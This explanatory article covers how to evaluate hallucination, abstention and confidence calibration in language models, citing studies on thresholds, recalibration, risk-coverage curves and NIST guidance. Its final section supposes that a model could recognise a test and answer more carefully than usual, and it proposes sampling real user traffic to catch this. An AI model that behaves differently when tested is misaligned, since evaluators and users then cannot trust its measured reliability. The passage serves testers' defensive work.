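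| Model | Right / wrong, no check | Right / wrong, with check | Net score, no check | Net score, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised its net score. When the prompt stated a threshold of 75% or 90%, the models abstained more often, but without the check all four still scored below zero, which is worse than they would have scored by declining every question.

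These results show that the grading rule can determine whether a useful safeguard looks worthwhile. They don't show that new grading rules would change how developers train models, because the researchers didn't train any models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

The change also faces commercial and practical objections. In *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, Tangermann reports that Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, sees no economic incentive for AI companies to make it. Users may prefer a product that always answers, at least until its mistakes harm them. Kalai and colleagues note that users rarely state a threshold, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained leaves no place for an answer like "I would guess 1912".

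### Do models follow a stated threshold?

The proposal also assumes that models can apply the threshold they are given. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of small open models with three to eight billion parameters. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should never lower abstention.

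Moon also ran what amounts to a contradiction probe on the decisions. A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold should also decline it at 90%, unless its estimate of being right has changed. On average, the models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions, and one did so on 40%. The threshold had little effect even when Moon told the models how likely their answers were to be right.

Larger models may do better, since the four in Kalai and colleagues' study responded to the threshold. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that several frontier models almost never abstained, even under extreme penalties. A tester should therefore vary the threshold and check that the decisions change accordingly, because a high abstention rate may only be a response to the wording.

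### Applying the threshold outside the model

The company can instead have the model answer every question and use separate software to withhold answers whose confidence scores fall below the threshold. This guarantees that a higher threshold never lets more answers through. Withholding answers this way improves results only if the confidence scores are accurate near the threshold, which usually requires recalibration on labelled questions.

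Moon did this with P(True), the model's estimate of the probability that its own answer is correct, and recalibrated the scores without reversing the order of any two. At a 50% threshold, the software accepted 46% of answers, and 71% of those were right. At 75% it accepted 17%, of which 82% were right, and at 90% it accepted 4%, of which 89% were right. At the 50% threshold, the software clearly did better than letting the models decide, but the difference was uncertain at 75% and small at 90%.

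For one model, OLMo 3 7B, Moon also varied the number of labels used for recalibration. The net scores here use a 75% threshold, so an error costs 3 points and declining everything scores zero:

| Labelled questions | Net score per question |
|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | −0.887 |
| 100 | −0.042 |
| 200 | 0.023 |
| 2,540 | 0.036 |

The first 200 labels brought most of the improvement, though other models and tasks may need more.

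#### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve shows coverage and risk at every possible confidence threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the earlier example of 100 answers with confidence of 0.9 or 0.6, answering everything gives 100% coverage and 26% risk, while answering only when confidence is 0.9 gives 60% coverage and 20% risk. Any other threshold either gives one of these two results or rejects every answer.

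Researchers often plot accuracy against the share of answers rejected, and use the area under that curve to compare confidence methods. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, show that the ranking can depend on how a program fills the gaps between points. It can draw straight lines, or it can draw steps that change only at real thresholds. These are the areas for Qwen3-32B, averaged over four classification tasks:

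| Source of confidence | Straight lines | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four answers | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
| One stated number | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Higher of two stated numbers, for two guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Average of several stated numbers | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
| Token confidence | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

Most of the drop for agreement probably comes from the end of the curve. By convention, accuracy is 100% when the model rejects everything. Suppose all four answers agree on 80% of items, and 70% of those answers are right. A straight line from that point to the end of the curve gives an average accuracy of 85% over a range where no threshold can do better than 70%.

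Gaps between thresholds matter less elsewhere. When Qwen judged whether film reviews were positive, more than half its stated confidences were exactly 95%. Rejecting 23.6% of its answers gave 97.9% accuracy, but the next threshold, which gave 98.7%, rejected 39.7%. A user who wanted 98% could expect to reach it by rejecting a random subset of the tied answers, for a total of about 26% rejected. Merdjanovska and colleagues instead propose averaging over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. This breaks most of the ties and reaches 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of answers.

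### Using both signals together

Consistency and confidence can also determine how much checking an answer gets. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) ask a model to judge a claim, and they measure its certainty by the gap between the probabilities of "true" and "false". They then ask it to explain the claim twice, once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false. Given the claim that Australia's capital is Sydney, a model that knows the capital should mention Canberra in both explanations. An inference classifier scores how far the explanations contradict each other, and consistency is 1 minus that score.

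| Certainty | Consistency | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answers without searching |
| High | Low | Searches for evidence on the point where the explanations conflict |
| Low | High | Asks the model what information is missing, then searches for it |
| Low | Low | Searches repeatedly, reviewing the evidence each time |

Wang and colleagues combine the two signals into one confidence score by taking their harmonic mean, which stays low if either signal is low. For example, certainty of 0.9 and consistency of 0.2 give 0.33. On a set of scientific claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE was 0.129 with this score, compared with 0.235 for its stated confidence. However, the score is not a probability of being right, since a model that assigns 70% to "true" and 30% to "false" gets a certainty of only 0.4. Some of the improvement may come simply from giving an overconfident model lower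 scores.

The full system usually did better than four earlier fact-checkers. With GPT-4o, its F1 score on false claims that required several facts was 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best of the others. Searching on the point of conflict also did better than a general search when certainty was high and consistency was low. The main risk is in the first row of the table, where the system would repeat a firm misconception without looking anything up, so a tester should label plenty of answers from that row.

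*A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* describes a simpler method for users. An engineer asked four models, with web search on, for the total playing time in a season of each of eight sports leagues, repeating each question five times. The models' accuracy tracked the stability of their answers but not their stated confidence. Part of that relation is arithmetic, since one bad answer among four good ones lowers both the average accuracy and the measured stability. For a little-known Finnish basketball league, some models consistently guessed too many games, so their answers were stable but wrong. The engineer therefore suggests first asking the model an easy question about the topic with web search off, and not relying on it for that topic if it cannot answer.

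A single set of questions can also serve both checks. An independent data scientist asked six OpenAI and Anthropic models how many species there were in various bird genera, families and orders, with each question in a separate session. The models gave low, middle and high estimates, meant as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. A genus cannot contain more species than its family, so a middle estimate of 40 for a genus contradicts one of 30 for its family. The same rule applies to the low and high estimates. The answers can also be checked for calibration against a published bird list. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the true counts should fall between its low and high estimates.

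Some models gave inconsistent estimates, but with 54 questions per model, the test was too small to tell the largest models apart. Even a perfectly calibrated model could easily have between 69% and 91% of the true counts fall within its ranges. Experts also revise and dispute bird classifications, so a model could break the nesting rule by drawing on different lists in different sessions.

### What official guidance asks for

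Official guidance on these questions is recent and mostly voluntary. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST invited comments in 2026 on draft practices for language model benchmarks. It describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

A second NIST publication distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. If the expense model gets 174 of 200 questions right, its accuracy on those questions is 87%, but its accuracy on next year's questions could easily be five points higher or lower. NIST tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and recommends using statistical models to estimate this wider accuracy, its uncertainty and the difficulty of each question.

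NIST also lists open questions for evaluators, including how to communicate uncertainty and which human baselines to use. The expense model's error rate is more informative when compared with the accountants' own. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document hosted by Singapore's AI safety institute, excludes the interpretation of results, so the company has to decide for itself whether a given error rate is acceptable.

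### Where the assessment can fail

#### The mix of questions changes

A correction fitted to one mix of questions can fail on another. When Moon recalibrated the models on general trivia and applied the result to questions that included many obscure people and things, the software let through 29% of answers at the 75% threshold and scored worse than it would have by declining every question. The correction fitted to the second set was too cautious on general trivia, so it withheld some useful answers but caused less harm.

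After launch, the company can track the conflict rate and the share of questions withheld, neither of which needs labels. A sudden change in either is a reason to collect new labels. Stable figures are weaker evidence that the answers are still accurate, because a new travel policy could make many old answers wrong without making the model less consistent or confident.

#### The model has seen the test

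Test questions that leaked into the training data can make a bad confidence threshold look safe. Suppose a model answers 60 new questions with at least 80% confidence and gets 45 right, or 75%. If the test also contains 50 questions that the model memorised in training, and it answers them all correctly with at least 80% confidence, its measured accuracy above the threshold is 95/110, or 86%. The company would conclude that answering makes money when it loses money on new questions.

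Recent private requests are less likely than a public benchmark to have leaked into training data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. Rewording a benchmark's questions can also help reveal leakage, since a model that does much better on the published wording may have memorised it.

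#### The errors are linked

Labels can share the model's mistakes. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) warns that when the model that writes an answer and the model that judges it come from the same family, their agreement may reflect a shared error, which makes the answers look more accurate than they are. Strict matching against a reference answer can make them look less accurate, because the reference may omit a valid form of the answer, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. Having people check a random sample of the labels, including those for answers marked right, would reveal both problems.

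#### The model behaves differently when tested

Small differences between the test and normal use can change a model's behaviour. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain according to a stated threshold, and at a threshold of 75% the model answered only 1% of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%. A test without that line would have been little help in predicting the behaviour of a product that used it. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* avoids a similar problem by grading products on plain questions, without stating how it will score errors and abstentions.

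A model might also recognise a test and answer more carefully than usual. More test questions wouldn't help, because they would also measure only how the model behaves when tested. The tester could slip questions with known answers into ordinary traffic, but the model might recognise those too. A safer method is to label a random sample of answers the model has already given to real users, since the model could not have known which ones the tester would choose.
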